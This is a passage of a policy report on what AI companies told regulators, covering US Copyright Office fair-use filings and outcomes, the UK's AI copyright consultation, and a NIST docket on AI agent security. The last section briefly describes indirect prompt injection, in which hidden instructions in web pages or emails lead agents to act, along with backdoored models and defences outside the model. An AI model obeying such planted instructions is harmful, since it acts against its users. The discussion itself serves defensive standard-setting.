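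It is also hard to infer motive from a call for more evidence. Casper and colleagues list California governor Gavin Newsom, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among those who have made such calls, and they warn against treating this varied group as one camp.

A better test would look at what the same company says about disclosure. If a company wants regulators to wait for evidence but also supports incident reporting and outside testing, its proposals could eventually lead to regulation. It is much more reasonable to suspect a company of trying to delay regulation if it opposes those measures too. Tran and colleagues' data don't include what each comment asked for, so their interpretation remains a plausible guess.

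### Issue advocates and honest brokers

In their last interpretation, the researchers describe companies as "issue advocates" and civil society groups as "honest brokers", terms from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. In *SERIES*, an online introduction to his book on the subject, Pielke defines an issue advocate as an expert who tries to reduce the range of choices, often to one preferred outcome. An honest broker tries to clarify or widen the range, as a travel website does when it lists the available flights without recommending one.

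These definitions depend on the options a commenter presents, which the number of sources cited does not measure well. A privacy group that cites 60 studies in support of a ban is still an issue advocate. A company that sets out four ways to define a chip threshold, with the drawbacks of each, would be much closer to an honest broker even if it cited no sources. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment endorses, and they offer their measures only as signs of a commenter's capacity to widen or narrow the evidence before an agency.

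Even on those terms, the division is not clear-cut. Civil society groups are the largest category among the 38 heaviest self-citers, and the researchers treat heavy self-citation as narrowing the evidence. They also liken universities and government bodies to Pielke's "science arbiters", who answer factual questions for decision-makers, on the grounds that each cites the kind of material its own institutions produce. That fits the universities, but government bodies' lead over companies was larger in citing research articles than in citing government documents, although the estimate for research is very imprecise.

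Pielke considers advocacy essential to a healthy democracy and thinks committees make better honest brokers than individuals do. He most strongly criticizes "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as if it followed from the science, which a long list of references can help them do. He also notes that a decision may not need an honest broker if advocacy groups together cover the available choices. For an agency reading a docket, it is then more important that every side comments, and can afford to keep commenting, than that any one commenter is neutral.

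## What did AI companies and investors tell the US Copyright Office, and what did it conclude?

The US Copyright Office registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law, but the courts decide whether an AI company has infringed a copyright. The Office opened its AI docket in August 2023 with a notice, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), that asked for views to help it assess whether Congress or regulators needed to act. Companies had reason to answer because Congress and the judges hearing the lawsuits over training data might follow the Office's advice.

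The central issue in the lawsuits is fair use, the doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. Developers copy enormous numbers of books, articles and images to train a model, and copying a protected work without permission is infringement unless an exception applies. To decide whether a use is fair, judges weigh its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. When they consider purpose, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different aim or character. The Supreme Court made that harder to show in May 2023, when it ruled in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* that Warhol's portrait of Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, served much the same purpose as the photograph when the foundation licensed it to a magazine.

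OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Stability AI argued in their comments that training AI models is fair use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023). So did Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups.

### The companies' case

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts or ideas, so the companies emphasized what a model takes from a work. Microsoft (2023), which filed jointly with its subsidiary GitHub, explained that training software turns words into numbers and hides some of them, the model guesses the missing ones, and the software adjusts the model's weights according to how well it guessed. Microsoft said the finished model holds patterns and concepts, not the training data. According to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*,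 OpenAI gave the example of a model that sees many pictures labelled "cup", learns what cups look like, much as a child does, and can then draw a new one. Meta went further and argued that training might not engage copyright at all, and that if it did, it was fair use.

Anthropic (2023) set out the legal version of this argument in detail. It called the copying "merely an intermediate step" and relied on two groups of cases. In one, courts let Google scan whole books to build a search tool because users saw only snippets. In the other, courts let companies copy a rival's game software to work out how to make compatible products. The copying in all these cases was extensive, but it did not give the public the original work. Anthropic argued that its chatbot, Claude, belonged in the same category.

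Anthropic also argued that the legal test for market harm is whether a new product substitutes for the original, not whether it adds competition, and that even new works of the same class can be fair use. It conceded that AI might cause "short-term economic disruption", but thought policymakers should deal with that outside copyright law. Microsoft made a similar point, arguing that a reader who memorises a poem doesn't make the poem any less valuable. But its argument assumed that the person has "legal access" to the work, a condition several developers would later have trouble meeting.

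On practical grounds, the companies argued that nobody could license training data at the necessary scale. According to The Decoder, Meta said no market could cover everything its models need, and that deals with individual owners would reach only a "minuscule fraction". Andreessen Horowitz's *Comments of a16z* (2023) gives the fullest explanation. Models train on billions of pieces of text from millions of websites, and often no one can tell who owns a blog post or a customer review. The firm compared this with the collective licence for streamed music, which covers about 25 million songs, and said the Office already struggles to get those royalties to the right people. It predicted that any scheme paying owners more than a negligible sum would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which only the largest companies could afford. It did not show how it reached that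 figure.

This is a strong argument against licensing everything, but a much weaker one against licensing works that owners actively sell. Andreessen Horowitz anticipated this objection and called such deals irrelevant because they would cover a small part of the data a model needs. OpenAI soon made some anyway, paying for what it thought fair use did not cover. After meeting Copyright Office staff in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it paid for non-public material, such as archives, and for the right to display long excerpts, but did not enter partnerships solely for publicly available data.

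### Investor reliance, China and the case for no new law

Andreessen Horowitz's most distinctive argument was that changing the copyright rules would upset investors' settled expectations. Over the past decade or more, it wrote, investors had put "billions and billions of dollars" into AI on the understanding that copyright law permits copying to extract statistical facts. The firm said this money had made the United States the world leader, and that a change would endanger future investment, and with it American competitiveness and national security. *Please regulate AI*, an Associated Press story published by KTVZ, quotes Meta making a similar claim to the Office, that the American AI industry was built partly on the understanding that copyright law does not forbid training AI on copyrighted material.

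There is some evidence that developers did believe this. OpenAI's *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection*, filed in a 2019 docket of the US Patent and Trademark Office, already argued that training is fair use under current law. But the Patent Office had asked whether existing law adequately addressed the legality of training on copyrighted material, which suggests that not everyone thought the matter was settled. Investors who knew the question was open were taking a legal risk. Reliance also isn't one of the four fair use factors, although the statute doesn't stop judges from considering others. The argument works better as a warning to Congress about the economic cost of a strict rule than as a reason the copying was lawful.

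The warning about China has a similar weakness. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that "overzealous enforcement" of copyright could cause the United States to lose the contest for global AI dominance, but it cited no evidence of how much licensing costs would slow American developers. Meta opposed a duty to disclose training data, arguing that it would expose trade secrets to "our foreign rivals". Anthropic's argument was milder. It listed countries whose copyright laws accommodate AI training, including Japan, Singapore and Israel, and warned that differing national rules might push development overseas.

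The companies therefore asked for little change to the law. Google wanted courts to apply existing principles case by case and thought early legislation would do more harm than good. OpenAI urged the Office to be cautious about proposing new laws. Anthropic and Microsoft said current law could already deal with a chatbot that reproduced a protected work, and Anthropic added that the user who typed the prompt would usually be responsible. If training is already lawful, a new statute would not benefit developers and could do them serious harm.

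The firms differed mainly in what they were willing to offer copyright owners.

| Firm | What it offered owners | What it resisted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ways to block its crawler and to keep images out of the training data for DALL-E, its image generator | Hasty new legislation |
| Google | A control that lets websites opt out of training | Legislation before the courts had ruled |
| Microsoft | An opt-out control, and talks with owners about data partnerships | Any duty to obtain consent for accessible works |
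| Meta | Individual deals, which it thought could cover very little | Licensing by statute; mandatory disclosure of training data |
| Anthropic | Compliance with websites' instructions to crawlers, and willingness to discuss "appropriate permission regimes" | A licence for all training; summaries of copyrighted works used, as the EU was then proposing |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Nothing comparable, since it trains no models | Voluntary, collective and statutory licensing |

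The opt-outs were of limited use to copyright owners. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright*, a blog post on the filings, objects that each opt-out covers only one company's models and uses a format that company chose, so owners must opt out separately with each developer. The Decoder noted that opting out also doesn't affect models a company has already trained.

### How publishers and creators answered

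The Office then accepted replies until 6 December 2023, which gave copyright owners the chance to answer the companies by name and page number.

The Association of American Publishers' *Reply Comments* (2023) first disputed the reliance argument, saying that because fair use depends on the facts of each case, nobody could have a settled expectation about an entirely new use. If expectations counted, the publishers added, so did their own expectation that companies would ask before copying. They noted that some of the supposedly struggling young firms were worth $80 billion to $90 billion. On China, they argued that if the United States did not uphold its own copyright law, other countries would be unlikely to uphold it either, which would hurt American exports of books, films and music. They also found it ironic that Meta wanted its own trade secrets protected while it copied other people's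 property.

The publishers answered the pattern argument by saying that the order of an author's words *is* the expression. They quoted Google's statement that generative models are not information retrieval systems, and reasoned that if a model doesn't look up facts, it must have learned how authors put words together. Their claim that training extracts *only* expression goes too far, since models also answer factual questions about the texts they were trained on. But the companies' claim that training extracts only unprotected information is also overstated, because a model that can write in a novelist's manner has learned something about how novelists write.

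The publishers rejected the comparison with human learning because a developer copies a book and a person reading it does not. They cited a 1965 report in which the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, wrote that storing a whole work in a computer would count as reproduction. The same passage left room for fair use, so it establishes only that the companies need a defence.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, answered the legal precedents one by one. In a 2003 case, a court found it fair for a search engine to copy a photographer's pictures and display them as thumbnails in its results. The court considered the thumbnails' purpose, which was to help people find images, as well as their smaller size. By the same reasoning, the Alliance argued, a court should judge an image generator by the pictures it produces, which can serve the same purpose as the photographs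 it trained on. The Alliance also noted that Anthropic had based its confidence largely on decisions older than *Warhol*.

I find this the best of the owners' replies, because it explains why the older cases came out as they did.

The companies' best response is that most outputs copy no particular work and so do not infringe. The underlying disagreement was therefore about whether copyright protects authors from new competitors who learned from their work but produce different work.

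Copyright owners and AI companies both asked for little new legislation because each side expected to win under existing law. The Copyright Alliance and Google both thought existing law was adequate and wanted courts to decide case by case. The publishers wanted Congress to act only if courts interpreted fair use too broadly.

Creators disagreed. Heidi Bond, a former law professor who writes romance novels as Courtney Milan, accepted that people may learn from books. But she pointed out that Google had scanned copies that libraries had obtained legitimately, whereas many AI developers relied on "outright piracy", according to an article reposted by Currier (2023). Authors Alliance (2023), a writers' group, considered training fair use and recommended a "wait and see" approach. *Artists Using Generative AI*, by Timm, Dadabots and colleagues, gathered signatures from professional artists who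 use the tools and wanted policymakers to hear from them. The Software Freedom Conservancy (2023), which supports free software, disputed Microsoft's position but also opposed compulsory licensing. Many programmers release code on condition that anyone who builds on it shares the result on the same terms, and a compulsory licence would let AI companies ignore that condition.

### Counting 10,371 opinions

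Gupta and Ilin, two economists from the consultancy Cornerstone Research, tried to analyze the whole docket in *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments*. They classed the 583 comments with a detailed, readable attachment as "expert" and separated them from the 9,788 without one. They gave a language model a question, a fixed set of answers and some examples that people had classified, then had people review its choices. They did not report how often the reviewers disagreed with the model.

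The model labelled 91.1% of the general comments negative towards AI, compared with 51.8% of the expert ones. Among the experts, 75% of content creators were negative, but only 21.4% of technology companies were. Sentiment is a poor guide to a commenter's legal position, because a news publisher may like AI and still want payment for its articles.

The economists Gupta and Ilin concluded that there was widespread support for applying fair use to AI training, but they did not publish the share of comments in favour. Of the 583 expert comments, 242 addressed the question, and 39% of those, or about 94, argued that fair use should not cover training. The remaining 61% may include many comments that took no side. On a separate question, whether people should be able to copyright AI-assisted work, about 42% of the experts who commented were neutral. If the neutral share on fair use was similar,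 only about 19% supported the companies, about half the share that opposed them.

A classifier like this can show who commented and which questions interested them. It can't assess which side has the better argument, and it counts submissions from an association of hundreds of publishers and from a single illustrator as one comment each. It also misses the meetings that the Office continued to hold with interested parties after the comment period closed. The Office posted the parties' letters about these meetings. In one, Meta (2024) recorded that its staff met officials in May 2024 to discuss its new Llama 3 model and other developments since the docket closed.

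### What the Office concluded

On 9 May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office released a "pre-publication" version of its findings on training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). The Office wrote that it had drawn on the comments throughout, and it opened with the companies' warning that licensing would throttle the technology and creators' fear that models would compete with them using their own work. The footnotes also cite what OpenAI, Google, the publishers and the film studios told the White House two months earlier in the separate consultation on the AI Action Plan.

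The Office concluded that some training will be fair use and some will not, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*. Neither side got the general answer it wanted, because the result depends on which works a developer used, where it got them, what it used them for, and what controls it put on the outputs.

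The companies did best on the question of purpose. The Office agreed that training a general model on a large, varied dataset "will often be transformative", because it turns a mass of examples into something that can perform many new tasks. But it accepted the Copyright Alliance's point that "training alone is rarely the ultimate purpose", so it placed uses on a scale. A model that screens social media posts for abuse is highly transformative, while one trained on a popular cartoon to produce pictures of its characters is not. In between, a model trained on a particular kind of work to make content for the same audience is "at best, modestly transformative".

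The Office rejected the stronger forms of the pattern and human-learning arguments. It reasoned that a language model absorbs how authors choose and arrange words as well as what the words mean, and that fair use doesn't excuse everything people do to learn. It also concluded that a model's weights can contain copies of works the model has memorised. That weakens Andreessen Horowitz's claim that models store no protected material, though only for memorised works. The Office came close to Bond's view on pirated sources, concluding that a developer's knowing use of them should count against the developer without deciding the case.

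**Nature and amount.** The Office said little about the nature of the works, which varies from case to case. Copying whole works would normally count against a developer, but the Office accepted that many models need them. It also said the amount copied should matter less if a developer effectively prevents its model from reproducing protected text. This gave some legal value to the filters Anthropic had described in its filing.

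The companies lost most on market effect. The Office thought training could reduce authors' sales, for instance if a developer used pirated copies instead of buying books. It also endorsed "market dilution", the idea that a flood of AI-generated romance novels could harm romance novelists even if none of the new books copied theirs. Anthropic had argued that the law does not count this kind of competition. The Office acknowledged that it was in "uncharted territory" but called the risk serious.

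The Office again declined to generalise about licensing. It found that a market existed or was likely to develop for some sectors and some types of training, but doubted that one could cover every kind of work for every model. Andreessen Horowitz had treated the lack of a comprehensive market as a reason to dismiss partial ones. Jenner & Block's summary of the Office's fair use analysis doesn't mention investors' expectations, so the reliance argument seems to have had little effect on it.

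The Office recommended that the government let voluntary licensing develop and consider targeted intervention only if it proved necessary. Most of the companies had asked for this, but that isn't good evidence that they persuaded the Office, because it also found little support for statutory licensing among commenters generally, and copyright owners had their own reasons to prefer negotiating a price.

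### The objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the Office in 2023 that models mostly learn things nobody owns, such as that limes are green. The dilution theory was among the main targets of its 2025 response to the report, *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report on AI Training Errs on Fair Use*. The difficulty with the theory is that a writing course also produces new competitors for established novelists, and no one thinks the novelists can sue. The Office answered that the speed and scale of AI output make it different. That is plausible as economics, but the Office could cite little case law that treats scale as a reason to change the rule.

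The Office's use of lost licence fees could be criticised as circular. An owner loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence, and the fair use test is supposed to decide whether the developer needed one.

Commentators still dispute whether licensing is practical. An article in ProMarket acknowledged that leading developers had signed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars since 2023, but argued that mass licensing would never be realistic. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, argued that licensing is feasible for professionally created works. Both could be right, since a developer can make a deal with a publisher much more easily than with everyone who has written a restaurant review. The harder question is whether developers should have to license the works they can, such as a publisher's books, even if they could never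 license all the others.

### What the courts have decided

In February 2025, before the report came out, a federal judge in Delaware found that Ross Intelligence had no fair use defence for copying Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a competing legal search tool. The judge noted that the tool was not generative AI. The decision was still awkward for Anthropic, whose comment had cited a more favourable 2023 ruling in the same case, before the judge changed his mind. Ross appealed, and the appeals court heard the case in December 2025.

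Two California rulings in June 2025 dealt directly with generative models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was highly transformative and a fair use. He rejected the market dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. But he refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books. In a passage quoted by the copyright blog Copyhype, he wrote that the company could have bought books but "preferred to steal them". Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion.

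Anthropic's 2023 comment did not mention the pirated library described in that ruling. When the Office asked what it trained on, the company listed public information from the internet, datasets it had obtained commercially, material from users and contractors, and data it generated itself. It also said it carried out "legal and ethical diligence" on its data. The Office had no power to check such answers, and people reading the docket at the time had no way to know what was missing.

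Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. He thought the dilution argument could win in a better-prepared case and that unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances. He also called it ridiculous to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology. He reasoned that if copyrighted works were as necessary as companies claimed, the companies would find a way to pay for them.

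The judges therefore split over the Office's most original idea. Both agreed with the companies that authors could not count lost fees for training licences as market harm. Both were also at least as favourable as the Office to the companies' central claim, that training is transformative.

### What happened to the report and the Register

The Trump administration dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, the day after the Office released the report. Joe Morelle, a senior Democrat in the House, linked her removal to her refusal to "rubber-stamp" Elon Musk's plans to train AI on copyrighted works. The timing is consistent with his explanation, but the administration had dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden, the day before the report came out, so it may have been replacing the Library's leadership regardless of the report.

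The Office had promised a final version "in the near future" with no substantive changes. It had not issued one by July 2025, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025). *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, a note from the law firm Manatt, said the draft should still carry some persuasive weight in the pending lawsuits, though how much was unclear.

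Perlmutter sued, arguing that only the Librarian of Congress could remove her. In September 2025 a divided appeals court allowed her to return to work while the case continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and in January 2026 the justices put off a decision until they had ruled in two other cases about the president's power to dismiss officials.

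## Why did the UK drop the copyright option that technology firms favoured?

The AI companies mostly asked the US government to leave copyright law alone, because they expected fair use to protect them. British law has no fair use doctrine, and its text and data mining exception, which allows copying for computer analysis without a licence, covers only non-commercial research. Companies therefore generally need the copyright owners' permission to train commercial models on protected works in Britain, and OpenAI and Google asked the UK government for a new law.

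In 2022 the Conservative government said it would extend the copyright exception for text and data mining to cover any purpose, but it dropped the plan after copyright owners objected, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Talks between developers and the creative industries on a voluntary code then broke down.

### The four options

The Labour government tried again on 17 December 2024, when it opened a ten-week consultation. In the foreword to the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024), ministers wrote that the "status quo cannot continue". They argued that copyright owners could neither control the use of their work in training nor get paid for it, while leading developers trained their models in countries with clearer or looser rules. They offered four options:

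- Option 0: make no change to the law.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright, so that developers need a licence in all cases.
- Option 2: create a broad exception that lets anyone copy works for data mining, including AI training, with few or no restrictions.
- Option 3: create the same exception but let owners opt out of it, and make developers disclose more about what they train on.

Ministers preferred the opt-out exception, which resembles EU law. Under it, copyright owners who opted out could sell licences, and developers could use everything else for free. Ministers called disclosure by developers a prerequisite, and suggested the exception should start only once owners of every size had a workable way to opt out. They acknowledged the existing tools had "significant technical limitations".

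### Who answered

The government received a little over 11,500 replies, 10,112 of them through its online survey and the rest by email. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included preferences from the online replies alone. Three months later, the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the preferences officials could find in the emails.

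| Option | Online replies only | Online replies and emails |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7% | 10% |
| Licensing in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Broad exception | 0.5% | "Very low number" |
| Opt-out exception | 3% | 3% |
| No stated preference | 1.5% | Not given |

These are shares of the people who chose to respond, not of a sample of the public, and those who feared for their income had the most reason to reply. The department itself attributed the result partly to the large response from individual creators and the creative industries. Officials also warned that the replies from AI users might not reflect the full variety of sectors that use AI. A hospital or small retailer that would gain a little from cheaper AI tools had no strong reason to fill in a copyright survey.

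More than 3,000 replies followed templates that campaigning organisations had distributed, and officials recorded each one separately. But the templates don't explain the majority for licensing. Even if all 3,000 came through the online survey and chose licensing, about 83% of the remaining online replies would still have chosen it.

However, the 88% figure overstates the demand for stricter copyright law. Many of those who chose licensing in all cases thought the law already required it, and few wanted to narrow the existing exceptions. They mainly wanted developers to disclose their training data so that owners could enforce their existing rights. The "no change" option included no disclosure rules, so a novelist who liked the current law but couldn't tell who had copied her books had good reason to choose licensing. A more informative figure is the 95% of online respondents who chose either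 licensing or no change, and so rejected any new exception for AI training.

The emails also suggest that the survey's format mattered. If officials calculated both sets of figures as shares of all replies, only about a third of the people who emailed chose licensing in all cases, and about as many wanted no change.

### What the technology firms asked for

According to the department, most technology respondents, including AI developers, favoured either the opt-out exception or the broad one. They agreed that Britain needed an exception but disagreed about which kind.

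The government had promised to publish only a summary of the replies, so the public can't read them all as it can on Regulations.gov. Google and OpenAI released theirs because a House of Commons committee asked them to, according to *UK AI and copyright consultation* (2025), a comparison of the two replies by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) argues against the opt-out in detail. If opting out were easy, OpenAI argued, owners would withdraw most copyrighted material, and only the wealthiest companies with large stores of their own data could train advanced models. Developers would be roughly where they were under existing law, "except with added regulatory costs". Lawyers would also have to check before each new training run which works owners had newly reserved. OpenAI wanted the broad exception instead, provided developers used lawfully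 obtained copies, used them only for mining, and took reasonable steps to stop their models from producing infringing material.

The warning about concentration is somewhat persuasive for start-ups, which can't easily replace withdrawn data. It is less persuasive for OpenAI, which called itself a "medium-sized" challenger in the same submission that cited its $500 billion American infrastructure project. OpenAI also pointed out that Japan's music and animation industries kept growing after Japan adopted a flexible exception in 2019. That is weak evidence that the exception did no harm, because nobody knows how fast the industries would have grown without it.

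Google (2025) called the broad exception the most competitive option but said copyright owners should have "choice and control". It therefore backed an amended opt-out, with a further exception for commercial research. This resembled the government's plan, but Google rejected ministers' reason for it, which was that opt-outs would lead to paid licences. Maher (2025) reported in *‘Unsustainable status quo’* that Google refused to treat the opt-out as a licensing mechanism. Google said that owners could forbid the use of their work but had no right to payment, and that no single work was necessary for training.

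Both companies also opposed detailed disclosure, which ministers had called a prerequisite. OpenAI wanted developers to describe their sources in general terms, without listing individual works or web addresses, and argued that longer lists would expose trade secrets. It also said greater transparency would "intensify rights holders' demands for mass data licensing". Copyright owners wanted transparency for that reason. The chairs of two Commons committees rejected the trade secrets argument, saying British law would protect the model itself but not the identity of its training data.

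The government's preferred option, the opt-out, attracted little enthusiasm in other replies. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, reported that some of its members saw it as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive. OpenUK (2025), which represents open-source technology businesses, preferred the broad exception. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank, called the opt-out "the most problematic option". The IP Federation, which represents companies that own a lot of intellectual property, supported it more firmly and wanted the change "without delay". Keller (2025), replying for the Open Future Foundation, also supported it, having long regarded the EU's version as a sensible balance. But many technology firms accepted the opt-out only as a compromise, and most creators saw it as a threat.

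### From a stated preference to no decision

Parliament took up the subject before officials had finished reading the replies. It was already considering the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other uses of data. Members of the House of Lords, led by the film director Beeban Kidron, voted several times to add a requirement that developers tell copyright owners when they had used their work. The government used its Commons majority to remove the requirement each time.

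The two sides eventually compromised (Fairhurst, 2026, *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*). The Act imposed no duty on developers, but it required ministers to publish a report on AI and copyright and an economic assessment of all four options. It passed on 19 June 2025 and gave ministers nine months to publish both (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*).

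The progress statement that the Act also required came out on 15 December 2025, according to DLA Piper (2026). In it, the department published the 88% figure and said it was still considering all the options. On 18 March 2026, close to the legal deadline, the government announced that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but it did not name a new preference.

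The government also did not adopt the option that most respondents had chosen. Some copyright owners wanted developers who trained models abroad to comply with British law before supplying them in Britain. The government declined because it feared that some developers would withdraw their models from the country. It offered to develop best practice on disclosure instead of legislating, and did not intervene in the licensing market. The clearest legal change it proposed was minor, ending copyright protection for computer-generated works that have no human author.

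### Why ministers backed away

Ministers gave two reasons in the March report: the strength of the opposition, and continuing doubt about what the exception would achieve.

The number of replies can't fully explain the decision. Ministers cited the majority when they abandoned the opt-out, but they did not follow it on compulsory disclosure, which had strong support among the same respondents. The replies seem to have blocked one option without securing another. The timing also suggests that ministers didn't need the final count. Mishcon de Reya noted reports that the government's position was softening in May 2025, seven months before officials published any percentages. The previous government had already given up a broader exception after copyright owners objected, so ministers knew how hard the creative industries would fight.

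As part of the artists' campaign, more than 1,000 musicians put their names to *Is This What We Want?*, an album of near-silent studio recordings released on the day the consultation closed. In May, Elton John, Paul McCartney and about 400 others signed a letter asking the prime minister to support the disclosure duty. When the government changed course, the BBC ran the headline "Government backtracks on AI and copyright after outcry from major artists" (reproduced in beSpacific's *Report and impact assessment on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

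The headline gets the order of events right but doesn't establish the cause. The artists failed to get the disclosure duty at the height of their campaign, when the government could outvote its opponents in the Commons. They probably did make the opt-out more embarrassing to defend. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons culture committee, had compared it to letting burglars into any house without a sign on the door forbidding theft. In *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), an interview with ALCS, which collects royalties for writers, she stressed that the concern went well beyond famous names.

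The Lords' influence is easier to trace. Ministers never put the opt-out in a bill, so peers couldn't vote it down, but peers made ministers publish an economic case for it by a fixed date. Ministers had also learned how much resistance any future copyright bill would meet in the Lords. An inquiry by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2026) probably mattered less to the decision, because its report came out in the same month as the government's and ministers promised to consider its findings afterwards.

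The economic case for the option turned out to be weak. In 2024 ministers blamed unclear copyright law for driving AI training abroad. In 2026 they wrote that they had "limited and uncertain evidence" of how copyright affected AI in Britain, and couldn't say whether reform would bring in significant investment. Energy costs and the supply of computing power also influence where companies train, and any developer could keep training in the United States.

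The effect of the opt-out was just as hard to predict. Developers would still need licences for much of their data if most owners opted out, as they did already. If opting out proved too difficult, the exception would work much like the broad one, and owners would be trying to sell licences for material that developers could use for free. The UK government's economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offers only an "illustration" of the likely costs and benefits.

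Weak evidence alone can't explain the reversal, because the evidence was no stronger in December 2024, when ministers stated their preference for the opt-out. More plausibly, the opposition made the opt-out more politically damaging, and neither the government nor the companies could then show a benefit large enough to justify that damage. In this case the government, not industry, called for more evidence, and this delayed a change that technology companies had requested.

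The biggest companies also had less at stake than they implied in their submissions. Large AI firms told the government that they trained their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States. In November 2025 the High Court ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that a model could in principle be an infringing copy even if its developer had trained it abroad. But it cleared Stability's image generator because there was no evidence that the model contained Getty's pictures. Getty's argument could still succeed on appeal or in a case about a model that has memorised protected work. For now, a company can train a model in the United States and sell it in Britain with limited risk under British copyright law.

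The government kept that position, as OpenAI had asked when it argued that Britain should not restrict training that was lawful elsewhere. British start-ups that adapt existing models using specialist data had more to lose, because they are more likely to do their copying in Britain and can less easily afford to move it abroad.

### What has happened since March 2026

Alongside the report, the government announced a review of how creators can control the use of their work online. It also planned a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or face) and a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content.

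Several months later the government had still not decided whether to legislate on disclosure. *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition on Parliament's website, asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. It passed the 10,000 signatures needed for an official answer, and on 27 August the government replied that it was considering what developers could reasonably provide.

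Ministers and departments had changed in the meantime. Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to sit in the Cabinet, and copyright specialists noticed that there was no mention of IP (World IP Review, *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*). The government also moved work from the science and technology department, which had led the consultation, into two others. Nandy and Reynolds (2026), the ministers who now run those two departments, explained the move to a Commons committee in September.

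On 13 October Dinenage wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, to ask which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright. Her letter (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026) also asked when the government would launch the digital replicas consultation, which it had scheduled for the summer, and whether the labelling taskforce would still produce its interim report that autumn. She wanted answers by 30 October.

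## What do companies ask for when agencies write AI standards and guidance?

In the copyright dockets, AI companies mostly wanted governments to leave the law alone or loosen it. When an agency is writing technical standards or guidance, companies usually want it to publish something, and they care most about the document's form and whether compliance is mandatory.

The fullest recent example is CAISI's 2026 docket on the security of AI agents, systems that use a model to take actions such as sending emails, making purchases or running code. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, asked about attacks on agents, models with hidden backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with them. It excluded chatbots that can't act on their own, as well as hackers' use of agents.

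Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the docket in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a paper for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They counted more than 80 substantive comments from AI developers, banks, cybersecurity firms, defence contractors, trade associations and others.

### What most commenters agreed on

The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, a Cybersecurity Framework and an AI Risk Management Framework. Amazon, Microsoft, the trade association ITI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked for overlays or profiles, which would supplement these documents with guidance specific to AI agents.

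Companies that already follow the frameworks would save money this way, but commenters without that interest agreed with them. In *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, filed for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) also wanted NIST to find and fill the gaps in its frameworks.

The consensus is weak evidence of lobbying power, because NIST had partly invited it. Its notice listed its own publications and asked commenters which frameworks were most relevant. The most popular request was for NIST to finish work it had already begun. NIST had started a project on AI overlays in July 2025, and according to Siskind and colleagues, the overlays for agents were still unfinished in early 2026, although federal agencies were already deploying agents.

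Commenters also largely agreed that the main threat is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an agent that reads them may obey. Several firms argued that developers can't rely on the model to refuse, and that ordinary software outside the model must block forbidden actions. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a filing from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cited research in which attackers who adapted to a defence succeeded more than 90% of the time. The same defences had reportedly stopped almost all fixed attacks.

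This affects who is responsible when an agent does harm. Anthropic (2026) divided an agent into the model, the tools it can use, the software that runs it and the environment that confines it, and argued that the last two do most to determine how much damage a failure causes. Customers often control those two layers, so developers have an obvious interest in emphasising them. However, Hayum and colleagues similarly argued that two agents built on the same model can pose very different risks depending on how people deploy them. Siskind and colleagues went further and called most agent failures "authority failures", in which someone gave the agent a power it should never have had. Dividing responsibility this way is probably sound engineering as well as convenient for developers.

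### Who wanted anything binding?

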